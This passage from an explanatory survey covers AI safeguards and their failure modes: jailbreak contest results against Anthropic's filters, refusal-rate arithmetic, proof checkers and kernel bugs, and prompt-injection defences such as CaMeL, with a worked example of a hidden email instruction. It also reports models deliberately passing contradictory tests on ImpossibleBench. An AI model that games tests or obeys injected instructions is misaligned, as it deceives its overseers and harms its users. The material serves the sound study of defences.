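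The three newer designs all read the question and reply together, so pooling their results gives firmer evidence on whether this helps. They had 8 serious failures in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old design. A gap that large in their favour would occur by chance about 4% or 5% of the time. Reading the question and reply together therefore probably did help, as we would expect given the weakness it was meant to fix. We can't rank the three newer designs from these data.

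These calculations generously treat every query as a separate trial. The final design received 198,000 queries in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, or more than 110 an hour, so many must have been automated or slight variations on one idea. The researchers also changed the tests before the last two designs, replacing four of the eight questions, giving testers sample questions with marking guides, and shifting the rewards towards universal attacks. The designs did not all guard the same model, although the researchers doubt that this mattered much.

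The time attackers needed does not give a clearer comparison. Four jailbreaks got the model to answer all eight questions under the old design, and their finders reported spending 27 hours on average. The only such jailbreak against the exchange filter took 100 hours to find, and the one serious failure of the final design took 30 hours.

Cunningham and colleagues report that nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final design, meaning one that got detailed enough answers to all eight questions. Elsewhere in the paper, they define a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of the target questions. The one serious failure was a jailbreak that got answers to at least six of the eight, so it seems to qualify under this broader definition.

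The contest results also understated what determined attackers could do. No contestant found a jailbreak that got the design with a small filter followed by a large one to answer all eight questions, but experts outside the contest found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and considerable effort. The final design's clean record comes from the same kind of contest, so it is good evidence that casual attackers will fail but weaker evidence that a well-funded group will.

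### How many blocked exchanges are harmless?

Anthropic describes the final design's refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the 0.38% measured for the original system in 2025. But Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the old design refused only 0.073% of real traffic. The final design's rate is about a third lower than that, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The final design's main gain was therefore lower compute use. Its refusal rate comes from a trial run on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the researchers measured the others in their first week of real use, so small differences between the rates may mean little.

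Even when a filter blocks only 0.05% of exchanges, most of those it blocks can be harmless. Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day, and one in 100,000 is a real attempt to get weapons material. If the filter blocks 5,000 exchanges, including 95 of the 100 real attempts, the other 4,905, or 98% of those blocked, are harmless.

In general, let *h* be the share of all exchanges that are harmful, *d* the share of those that the filter catches, and *r* the share of all exchanges that it blocks. Then

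share of blocked exchanges that are harmful = *h* × *d* ÷ *r*

With *r* at 0.05% and *d* at 95%, the result depends almost entirely on how rare real attempts are:

| Harmful exchanges | Harmful and blocked, per 10 million | Harmless and blocked, per 10 million | Share of blocked exchanges that are harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 9.5 | 4,990.5 | 99.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 95 | 4,905 | 98% |
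| 1 in 10,000 | 950 | 4,050 | 81% |
| 1 in 2,500 | 3,800 | 1,200 | 24% |

Even a filter that caught every real attempt would block mostly harmless exchanges if fewer than one exchange in 4,000 were harmful. A filter can still be useful when most of its blocks are mistakes. In the example with 100 real attempts a day, the filter stops 95 of them and blocks about one harmless exchange in 2,000. But a single block is poor evidence against the user, and a company that closed accounts after one block would mostly be punishing innocent people.

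The average also obscures differences between users. If blocks were spread evenly, someone with 20 exchanges a day would be blocked three or four times a year. But most people never ask about anything close to weapons, while a toxicologist may do so every day and is likely to be blocked more often.

### Wider filters for more capable models

The 0.05% rate applies to filters with a narrow purpose. A filter for weapons material would not catch the shop's 50 bad drafts, fraud, false statements or an agent that deletes the wrong files. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said it was no longer certain that blocking a narrow selection of questions about biological weapons was enough, partly because models had become better at real scientific tasks. It extended the filters to most of biology and chemistry, to cyberattacks, and to attempts to copy the model's abilities by collecting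 its answers.

The wider filters intervened more often. At launch, they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, and the system passed the affected requests to a weaker model. The earlier 0.05% rate counts exchanges rather than sessions. If a session contained 20 exchanges and each were equally likely to trigger a filter, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of exchanges, or about five times the earlier rate.

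Anthropic deliberately set the filters to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless, and it calls these extra blocked requests a "safety margin". An attack that gets slightly past the filter then reaches something harmless or nearly so. This is the same approach as the shop's stricter threshold, applied to whole subjects.

A filter can't sort some requests correctly by their content, whatever its threshold. Professional security testers try to break into systems with the owner's permission, and criminals do much the same without it. In describing its cyber filters, Anthropic says the two differ in who is doing the work and with what authorisation, which a filter can't reliably establish from the text. The company therefore blocks such requests in Fable and controls these uses by vetting organisations before giving them access to Mythos, the same model with fewer restrictions.

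A drop in refusals can reflect a change in the rules. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the cyber filters intervene about 60% less often per session in Claude Code, partly because the new version allows users to look for software vulnerabilities, which the old filters often blocked. In biology, blocked requests fell sharply after the August update, mainly because fewer everyday health and educational questions were blocked. Professional research requests still go to a weaker model.

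Tests of Fable 5's filters repeated the pattern from the earlier contest. More than 1,000 hours of paid outside testing produced no universal jailbreak. One of Anthropic's partners found that the model complied with none of its harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, even when the partner used 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. But the UK government's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak in a few hours that got harmful answers to single questions, according to its red-team lead, quoted in SiliconANGLE (2026). After two more days, the jailbreak sometimes worked on tasks with several steps. Developers have had the chance to train against known techniques, so testing with those is a poor substitute for having people invent new ones.

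Even a minor bypass can lead to a model's withdrawal. The bypass that Amazon's researchers reported in June led the US government to impose export controls, and Anthropic withdrew both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all users. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved it on 26 June, but Fable 5 stayed offline for everyone until 1 July, more than two weeks after its withdrawal. Anthropic says that the bypass exposed none of Fable's distinctive abilities and that weaker models, including some of its own, could find the same vulnerabilities, which would mean that attackers gained almost nothing from it.

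### OpenAI's layered approach

OpenAI also uses a filter that needs little compute, followed by one that needs more. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the first stage in GPT-5's safeguards checks only whether the content concerns biology, while Anthropic's looks for signs of an attack. A topic check doesn't have to recognise a new kind of attack, but it presumably sends a lot of ordinary biology to the second stage.

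OpenAI reports that the newer GPT-6 Astra responds more safely to harmful requests than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. This result is for the trained model's responses, so it isn't comparable with the 0.05% refusal rate of Anthropic's separate filter. It shows that better training can reduce both kinds of error at once, which moving a filter's threshold cannot do. OpenAI says Astra's safeguards also include additional protections against misuse and monitoring that can stop unauthorised activity.

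### Anthropic's release pause

In November 2026, Anthropic concluded that its filters were not good enough for its next models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argued that the risk of misuse depends on which safeguards developers put in place and how they test them.

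Anthropic had made the opposite choice in June, when it launched Fable 5 with very broad biology filters. It later explained that waiting for more precise ones would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Because the pause pushed back product launches, Anthropic had a commercial reason to judge its filters adequate. Its admission that they were not is therefore more credible than a favourable test result from the same company would be.

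A filter that is adequate for one model may be inadequate for a more capable one, even if its error rate stays the same. Suppose attackers make 1,000 serious attempts and the filter misses 1% of them. Those ten successes may do little harm if the model can only repeat what is in textbooks, but a great deal if it can outperform experts. If each success becomes ten times as dangerous, the developer has to cut the false acceptance rate to 0.1% to keep the expected harm constant. The filter may also have to become more capable, because Ball and colleagues proved that some models can defeat any filter much weaker than they are.

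## When can a check give a guarantee?

Filters and AI verifiers make failures rarer, but they all let some bad outputs through. A proof checker can do better. It is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from a permitted rule. It applies the same rules whether a mathematician or a language model wrote the proof.

With a single check, reliability was *ct* ÷ (*ct* + (1 − *c*)*p*). If the false acceptance rate *p* is zero, this becomes *ct* ÷ *ct*, or 100%, however rarely the generator is right. A generator that writes one valid proof in a thousand attempts is then as safe to use as one that always succeeds, though much slower, and retrying adds no risk of accepting an invalid proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that proof writing is one of the best uses for language models because "it doesn't matter if they hallucinate nonsense", since the checker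 rejects invalid proofs and the model has to try again.

### A proof about the refund cap

Suppose the shop's refund function follows one rule. If the requested amount is more than $100, it pays nothing, and otherwise it pays the amount. The developer wants a proof of this specification: for every amount *x*, the payment is at most $100. A model might write:

1. Either *x* is more than 100, or it is at most 100.
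2. If *x* is more than 100, the function pays 0, which is at most 100.
3. If *x* is at most 100, the function pays *x*, which is at most 100.
4. So the payment is at most 100 in every case.

The checker compares lines 2 and 3 with the function's code and the rules of arithmetic. It accepts line 4 only because line 1 lists every possible case and lines 2 and 3 deal with them. If the model had left out line 3, the checker would have rejected the proof, even though the conclusion is true. The proof covers every amount, while testing the function on 10,000 amounts would not guarantee the result for the others.

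### Proofs for 123 software libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification start-up Theorem did this for real software. They began with fuzz tests, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of semi-random inputs and checks for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests on widely used open-source libraries. Fuzzing can find crashes but can't show that none remain. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude turned the fuzz tests into proofs, a kind of work that had taken experts years.

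EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs about compiled test programs, each of which passes its input to part of a library. Each proof shows that, for every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a failed assertion or a memory-safety error (reading or writing memory it shouldn't). The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no amount of fuzzing could cover them all. Claude wrote the proofs, and the proof assistant Rocq checked them with its kernel, the small core program that determines whether a proof is valid. The work took a few weeks.

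| | Proved | Not proved |
|---|---|---|
| Code | What 239 test programs in 123 libraries can reach | Other ways of using the same libraries |
| Inputs | Under 64 MB | Larger ones |
| Machine | A model of a RISC-V processor and Linux, with one thread and a fixed amount of memory | Other processors, and programs with several threads |
| Behaviour | The program exits normally | The program computes the right result |

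Claude also patched bugs it found. Where it did, the proof applies to the patched program, so people still running the old version don't benefit from it.

The restriction to RISC-V matters because most desktop computers and servers use x86 processors, and the same source code compiles to different instructions for each. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports that x86 is harder to model. That October, the security groups Zellic and V12 published a proof covering a complete Linux program on x86, which they believe is the first of its kind.

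The last row of the table shows the largest gap. An image library that turned every photograph upside down would satisfy a specification that only forbids crashes, and so would a login page that admitted the wrong user. Programmers call such faults logic bugs. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that these bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

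### What a user still has to trust

Anyone relying on these proofs can ignore how Claude found them, but has to trust Rocq's kernel, the specification and the model of the processor. All three are much smaller than the proofs. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) reports proofs about the code that encrypts messages in the Signal app. AI agents at Google DeepMind wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor rules, so the kernel checks about 250 lines for every line that a person has to read and trust. However, according to VPNLab's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026), the proof does not cover group chats, the phone apps, key generation or side-channel attacks, which exploit clues such as timing.

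Kernels can have bugs too. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean, the proof assistant most popular with mathematicians, accepted the proof, but it was invalid. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that Lean's kernel had failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition. The bug made it possible to "prove" any false statement. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of receiving a minimal example of the bug.

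A second, independently written checker called nanoda had also accepted the disproof. It inspected the part that Lean's kernel skipped, but the week-old version that Kumar used had an unrelated bug, and the proof contained an expression that triggered both bugs. On ordinary proofs, the two checkers' errors might have been almost uncorrelated. Low correlation offers limited protection when someone, or a model under pressure to produce a proof, can search for an input that both checkers wrongly accept.

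In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) took this as a reason to doubt the value of independent checkers. Paulson, who works on a rival proof assistant, knew of no case in which one had caught an error that the main kernel missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI cybersecurity model had helped find several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. These were flaws that researchers had searched for, not false proofs in circulation, but they show that a second checker can catch errors that the first misses.

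Lean's developers have since applied proof to the checkers themselves. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker that Claude wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision. The proof rules out programming mistakes in con-leche that would let it accept a contradiction. The proof still relies on Lean's official kernel, which checked it, and on the consistency of set theory. The compiler could also have bugs, so the developers translated con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. According to *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), mathematicians used con-leche to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis when it appeared in November 2026. Breitner, who supervised con-leche's development, had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without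 being asked to.

### Wrong and incomplete specifications

As kernels improve, more of the remaining risk lies in the specification. The theorem about the refund cap is true, but it allows a payment of −$50, which might charge the customer's card. It also allows ten refunds of $100 on the same kettle, or a function that never pays anybody. The developer would have to specify that amounts are positive, that refunds on an order never exceed its price, and that valid requests get paid.

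The same happens in mathematics. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ when *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers and *n* is at least 3. The Lean version uses natural numbers, which include zero in Lean, so it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the statement as well formed. People would discover this mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because the proof succeeds and nobody has a reason to recheck the statement.

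Reading the statement can be hard work. Axiom, an AI company, announced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. The meaning of its Lean statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the trickiest definitions carefully. Of the roughly 290 papers with Lean code that OpenAI released in October, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed that the main theorem had been checked.

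Some flaws escape every automatic check. In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, the pseudonymous author Sonny presents seven tiny Lean files, five of which appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. Three of the seven use misleading definitions or types. These three pass two separate kernels and can be caught only by reading the formal statement. The kernels are working correctly, since the proofs are valid for the symbols as defined.

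A checked proof may also differ from the argument that people read. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, with its Lean version and found that the two do not correspond. An AI translating a proof into Lean succeeds when Lean accepts the result, so it can replace a faulty step with one that works. Lean then confirms the formal theorem but does not check the written argument.

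Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that the bottleneck has moved to specifications and models because proofs have become easy to produce. They work for a company that sells this expertise, but the examples from mathematics support their conclusion.

### Tests that a program can pass without doing the job

Most software has a test suite instead of a formal specification, and passing the tests can guarantee even less. If the shop tests its refund code on three orders, a program that only stores those three answers would pass. A proof that covers every input rules out such a program, but it can't rule out other empty solutions. The blog post *log who watches the watchers* examines lean-zip, a file compression library that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct. One of the library's main theorems concerns compressing and then decompressing data. If a specification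 requires only that this process return the original data, a "compressor" that leaves every file unchanged will satisfy it.

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) added about 80 times as many tests to a standard set of programming problems, and the pass rates of AI-written programs fell by up to 28.9%. Most of the newly failing programs had unintentional errors that the original tests had missed. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tested whether models would deliberately exploit tests. It changed tests to contradict the written instructions, so a program could pass only by violating the instructions. In one version of the benchmark, GPT-5 passed on 76% of tasks. Hiding the tests from the models reduced the pass rate to nearly zero.

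A generator that can see its checker and try repeatedly will tend to find any way to pass the tests without doing the job. With a sound proof checker, repeated tries are harmless if the specification is right. If the specification is wrong, more tries make the model more likely to find the loophole.

### Letting ordinary code limit a model

A developer can specify what an email assistant must never do, even though nobody can write a formal specification of a helpful email. Such limits are useful against prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text the model will read, such as a web page or a message. The model receives the user's request and the attacker's text in the same input, and training cannot guarantee that it will always tell them apart.

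*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly from Google DeepMind, proposes a design called CaMeL that divides the work between two models. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program listing the steps. A quarantined model extracts information from untrusted text but cannot use any tools. Ordinary code runs the program. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that in CaMeL this code also labels every value with its source and who may read it.

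Suppose a shop employee asks the assistant to find a supplier's latest email and forward the delivery date to a customer.

1. The planning model writes four steps: fetch the email, extract the date, look up the customer's address in the order record, and send the date to that address.
2. The email contains a hidden line telling the assistant to send the customer list to a stranger. The quarantined model reads this line, but can only return a value for the date.
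3. The code stores the returned value and labels it as coming from the supplier's email.
4. Before sending, the code applies a policy to the address and the message. The address came from the shop's own records and the customer may see the date, so it allows the message.

The hidden line can't add a step, because the planning model never saw it. If the plan had instead taken the recipient's address from the email, an attacker could have supplied a false one without changing any steps. The label would show that the address came from an outsider, and the policy could block the message or require the employee's approval. The supplier's email could still give a wrong delivery date, because CaMeL only guarantees where data can go and doesn't check whether it is true.

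With its security guarantee in force, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-style tasks with planted attacks. An undefended system completed 84% and used only a little over a third as much text. Someone also has to write CaMeL's policies. Strict policies require frequent approval from the user, and people who get many such requests tend to approve nearly all of them, as Claude Code's users did.

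The guarantee also depends on the code that runs the plan. CaMeL's plans are written in a restricted form of the programming language Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that features such as Python's error handling make it hard to determine in advance where information can flow. *CaMeLoT* (September 2026) adds temporal logic, a way of writing rules about the order of events, so that code can check a plan before running it. For the shop, one rule might be that the system must look up an order before paying a refund. Another might be that every request eventually gets an answer, a rule that a system would break if it blocked everything.

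Planning before reading is hardest for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because each step depends on what the screen showed after the last one. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Mullins and colleagues (2026) had the planner write out branches in advance for the situations the agent might meet. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. The paper also describes a new attack, in which a manipulated screen steers the agent down a branch that the plan allows but the user didn't intend. The proof that no outsider can add a step holds during this attack, but the attack may still harm the user.

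### A proven boundary and a measured defence

*Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) keeps these two kinds of protection separate. It gives each source of text a trust level, from the operator's instructions (highest) through the user's request and retrieved documents to the web (lowest). Ordinary code assigns the level based on the channel the text arrived through, regardless of any claims the text contains about itself. A value made from several sources takes the lowest of their levels. The code chooses the operation based on the most trusted instruction and permits an outside action only if the inputs that control that action are trusted enough.

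Because there are finitely many levels, Shkolnikov could check every combination and prove that untrusted text can't change the operation or authorise an action. Combining more inputs can only lower the level, so the proof extends to chains of any length. It makes no assumption about the model, so it holds even if an attacker trained the model. It does assume that the operator labels the channels correctly and that nobody has tampered with the code.

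Untrusted text can still distort what the model writes, and Shkolnikov's defence against this is tested but not proven. The model first rewrites each less trusted source as plain facts, dropping any commands, and the system then marks each passage with its trust level. On attacks that were not used to develop the defence, this raised the share defended from 27% to 94% and reduced answer quality by about 4%. When testers adapted their attacks to the defence, the share was 87%. If an attacker could make five independent attempts at that rate, at least one would succeed about half the time, whereas the proven boundary does not weaken with repeated attempts.

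In the shop, a web page might get the assistant to tell a customer something false about a kettle, but it could not cause a refund. A developer can therefore move the most harmful outcomes behind the boundary and accept a measured failure rate for the rest.

### A simple channel that may be perfect

A system with both kinds of protection needs one calculation that combines them. Multiplying two failure rates is usually wrong, because both parts may fail on the same cases. Bev Littlewood and John Rushby found an exception in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"* (2012). They considered safety systems, such as a nuclear plant's shutdown equipment, in which a complex channel works alongside one simple enough that it may have no faults.

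The second channel is perfect if it would never fail on any case it could meet, and imperfect otherwise. Both channels can fail on the same case only if the second is imperfect, so

P(both fail) = P(first fails, second fails and is imperfect)

Dropping the requirement that the second channel fails on this case can only make the probability larger:

P(both fail) ≤ P(first fails, second is imperfect)

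For a given pair of channels with known probabilities, these two events are independent, which gives

P(both fail) ≤ P(first fails) × P(second is imperfect)

The last step treats the first channel's failure as independent of whether the second channel contains a fault. A hard case can make both channels fail together, but it can't put a fault into code that has none. Whether the second channel contains a fault was settled when its developers finished building it, so the first channel's failure is evidence that the case is hard, not that the second channel is faulty. The bound also allows for the worst correlation, in which a faulty second channel fails every time the first one does.

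Suppose the shop's generator requests a refund above $100 once in 500 cases, and the developer is 99% confident that the code enforcing the cap is perfect. The chance of an excessive payment is then at most 1/500 × 1/100, or 1 in 50,000. Ordinary testing can measure a failure rate of 1 in 500, while confidence in the cap comes from the code's simplicity and from proof. The developer therefore doesn't have to test for extremely rare joint failures, which is the problem Butler and Finelli identified.

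Doubts about the two channels can still be linked in the developer's mind. If both rest on the same misreading of the requirements, the first will fail more often than expected and the second is also more likely to be imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby handle this by setting aside a separate probability *C* for such a shared mistake and assuming the worst if it has happened:

P(both fail) ≤ *C* + (1 − *C*) × P(first fails) × P(second is imperfect)

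With *C* at only 1 in 10,000, the shop's bound rises from 1 in 50,000 to about 1 in 8,300, and most of it comes from shared mistakes, such as a wrong specification.

The failure rate of the first channel is an average over ordinary cases, and an attacker who can make the generator fail at will raises it to nearly 1. The bound then becomes the probability that the cap is imperfect, here 1 in 100. The bound also covers only missed dangers. Even a flawless cap will block a $150 refund that a customer deserves, so a developer has to count unnecessary interventions separately.

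### Driving has no full specification

No one has written an exact statement of good driving. In October 2025, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, gave the example of a car that could avoid a large puddle by briefly entering the opposite lane. A rule against crossing the line would forbid this, although a sensible driver might do it on an empty road. He used such cases to argue for end-to-end models, single neural networks that turn camera images into driving commands and learn these trade-offs from human driving.

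Parts of driving can be specified. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-Driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driving systems, worked out how much distance a car needs behind another. Let *v* be the rear car's speed and *u* the front car's, *s* the rear car's response time, *a* the most it might accelerate during that time, *b* the braking it can be relied on to achieve, and *B* the hardest the front car could brake. Then

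safe gap = *vs* + ½*as*² + (*v* + *as*)² ÷ 2*b* − *u*² ÷ 2*B*

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third its braking distance, and the last the front car's braking distance. With both cars at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), half a second to respond, and values of 2, 5 and 8 metres per second squared for *a*, *b* and *B*, the gap is about 29 metres. A car that keeps this gap cannot hit the one in front, provided the assumptions hold. Ordinary code can enforce the gap, but it relies on learned models to estimate the actual distance from cameras and other sensors. If they estimate 35 metres when the true gap is 20, the code will apply the formula correctly and still treat the gap as safe.

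Mobileye's *A Safety Architecture for Self-Driving Systems* (2024) deals with decisions that no formula covers, such as where the lane runs. A primary system proposes an answer, a guardian judges whether it is acceptable, and a fallback supplies another if the guardian rejects it. A majority vote would not work, because three systems might draw three slightly different lanes. The guardian design fails only if at least two of its three systems fail. If each failed independently 1% of the time, the design would fail about 1 time in 3,400 (3 × 0.01² − 2 × 0.01³).

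That figure assumes independent failures, which Mobileye tries to encourage by using different sensors and methods. A correlation of 0.1 between the primary and the guardian would make them fail together about once in 900 cases, a rate already several times the calculated total. Littlewood and Rushby's bound doesn't help much, since nobody could be confident that a learned guardian is perfect at judging lanes. The formula for a safe gap is a better candidate for a possibly perfect channel, but only for the part of the task after perception.

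Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, also keeps a separate check. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large learned model that generates the car's path and an onboard validation layer that verifies the path before the car follows it. Waymo can also train its model end to end, so end-to-end training doesn't rule out a separate checker. If nothing can reject the model's output, a rare misjudgement goes straight to the steering and brakes. A validator can block a bad path, but it can also reject a safe one, and a needless emergency stop can cause a crash.

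Crash records give good evidence about the whole car. Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of them at Waymo, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities and found 85% fewer crashes causing suspected serious injury. That was too few miles to compare death rates. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no worse than that of American drivers.

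Even a perfect count of crashes would not measure how well the checker works. Leaving aside crashes that others cause, the crash rate is roughly the rate at which the model proposes dangerous paths multiplied by the fraction of those paths that the checker accepts. One crash per million miles could come from 10 dangerous proposals of which the checker misses 10%, or from 1,000 of which it misses 0.1%. Removing the checker would multiply crashes by 10 in the first case and by 1,000 in the second. To tell the two cases apart, an investigator would need the paths that the checker rejected and an estimate of what would have happened if the car had followed them.

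Crash records also omit dangerous acts that don't cause a crash. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses, with no reported injuries. Although the law on school buses is one of the easier parts of driving to write down, the validation layer either had no such rule or had one and failed to recognise when it applied, and nobody could have told which from the crash figures.

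## What new failures arise when components are combined?

Combining components creates failures that no component has alone. For example, the shop's generator might request a refund of 45, meaning dollars, while the payment code reads amounts in cents. The customer would get 45 cents. The refund cap would not stop the payment, because 45 cents is under $100. A developer who tested the two parts separately would find nothing wrong with either.

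A mismatch like this is easy to fix once somebody notices it. Other failures are harder to notice because the check contributes to them. For instance, a filter can leak the data it is supposed to protect, and people may read less carefully because they know a check exists.

### Filters that reveal what they protect

The shop's content filter blocks replies that contain other customers' details. Suppose someone asks the assistant to repeat an address, and the filter blocks the reply only if another customer lives there. The person never sees a private record but can guess from a blocked reply that one exists.

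The more accurately a filter blocks customers' addresses, the more it reveals about which addresses belong to customers. Suppose 1% of the addresses people might try belong to customers. If the filter blocks 90% of customers' addresses and 10% of the others, a blocked address has about an 8% chance of being a customer's. If it blocks 99% of customers' addresses and 1% of the others, the chance is 50%, and with a perfect filter it is 100%.

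*Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) shows that several common safeguards can leak private data. These include filters that stop a model from repeating its training data and filters that compare different users' requests to spot attacks. Each safeguard's behaviour depends on private data, so an outsider can learn about the data by watching that behaviour. The researchers used the filter in GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, to work out that its training data ended in October 2021. In a simulated project that trained a model on several people's photographs, a defence against sabotage let an outsider tell with 85% accuracy whether a particular person had taken part. A strong attack that did not exploit the defence reached 67.5%.

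Safety filters can also leak their own training data. *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested filters built on four language models and found that outsiders could identify conversations used to train them, including those of users in vulnerable situations. Filtering by content did not prevent this, but adding random noise when the filter runs was a workable defence. Adding noise takes little compute, though it will presumably change some verdicts close to the threshold.

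Some databases have a similar problem because they run a user's search over every record and then remove the results the user isn't allowed to see. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (2026) reports that the response, or the time it takes, can still reveal hidden information, and calls the approach "fundamentally flawed" where users can make complex searches. The shop's document search should therefore cover only the customer's own orders, instead of covering all orders and filtering the results afterward.

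The remedy for the address filter is to make its verdict depend only on what the customer already knows. It could block every address except the customer's own. That would close the leak but cause more false rejections, for instance when a customer wants to confirm where a gift is going.

Privacy filters need careful design to prevent leaks, but leaks are a poor reason to remove them. In *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026), a filter was given what each answer was allowed to reveal and could only delete text. It cut full disclosures of sensitive connections by about 99% across six agent frameworks, but also made the systems refuse more writing tasks.

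### Parts that misread or ignore each other

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of how parts fail together. It came from a Berkeley group that included Zaharia, whose earlier essay had promoted compound systems. The study examined multi-agent systems, in which several language-model agents divide up a task. Six experts read about 150 records of these systems at work, averaging more than 15,000 lines each, and sorted the failures they found into 14 types. Three annotators then refined the definitions until they largely agreed on how to apply them. Finally, an AI judge labelled the full collection of 1,642 runs from seven frameworks.

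An earlier version of the study used only a little over 200 runs. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) quotes its figures, which changed surprisingly little as the collection grew:

| Kind of failure | Share in 200+ runs | Share in 1,642 runs |
|---|---|---|
| System design, such as repeating steps or not recognising that the task is finished | 41.8% | 44.2% |
| Coordination between agents | 36.9% | 32.4% |
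| Verification, including stopping too early | 21.3% | 23.5% |

Weak verification in the narrow sense accounts for 17.3% of the recorded failures, not of the runs. A check was missing or incomplete in 8.2% of the failures and gave the wrong result in 9.1%. These figures are somewhat less precise than they look, because the AI judge found only 77% of the failures that human experts had marked, and about 17% of the failures it reported were not on the experts' list. The systems ran on models from 2025 or earlier, so the proportions may be different now.

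In one run, an agent operating a phone app had the required username format but did not send it to its supervisor, and the supervisor never requested it. The logins kept failing, and the task failed. In another run, ChatDev, a simulated software company, wrote a chess program. Its reviewing agents confirmed that the code compiled, but no agent checked it against the rules of chess, and the program was unusable.

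Simple changes to ChatDev raised its task success with the same underlying model. Giving its "chief executive" agent the last word raised success by 9.4%, and adding a check against the overall goal of the task raised it by 15.6%. But many tasks still failed, and the check needs extra model calls and a clear statement of the goal.

Some misunderstandings are only about format. *MASLab* (2025) analysed the errors of AgentVerse, a framework in which a model must first list the agents it wants to recruit. With a small 14-billion-parameter model, badly formatted output caused about 22% to 57% of the errors, depending on the set of questions. Ordinary code can easily reject badly formatted messages, and it could also require every amount to have a currency unit. These checks won't solve the phone agent's problem, because a correctly formatted message can still leave out what the recipient needs.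 Cemri and colleagues found coordination failures even among agents that wrote to each other in plain English within one framework.

Later work has mostly added detail to the taxonomy. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* argues that the taxonomy concentrates on design faults, such as ambiguous instructions, and that failures that give no sign of trouble need separate treatment. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) breaks down the communication failures further and allows several labels per run, because causes often interact. It examined only runs that ended in a wrong answer, so it can't show how often agents misunderstand each other and still succeed. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) have also worked with IBM to apply the original taxonomy to agents that handle IT incidents, where a single success rate doesn't show a developer what to repair.

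### Checkers swayed by what they read

A verifier has to read the generator's work, and the text can affect its verdict for reasons unrelated to whether the answer is right. Jin and colleagues measured this with medical images and found that the model accepted more wrong answers when it skipped the step of examining the image without seeing any proposed answer.

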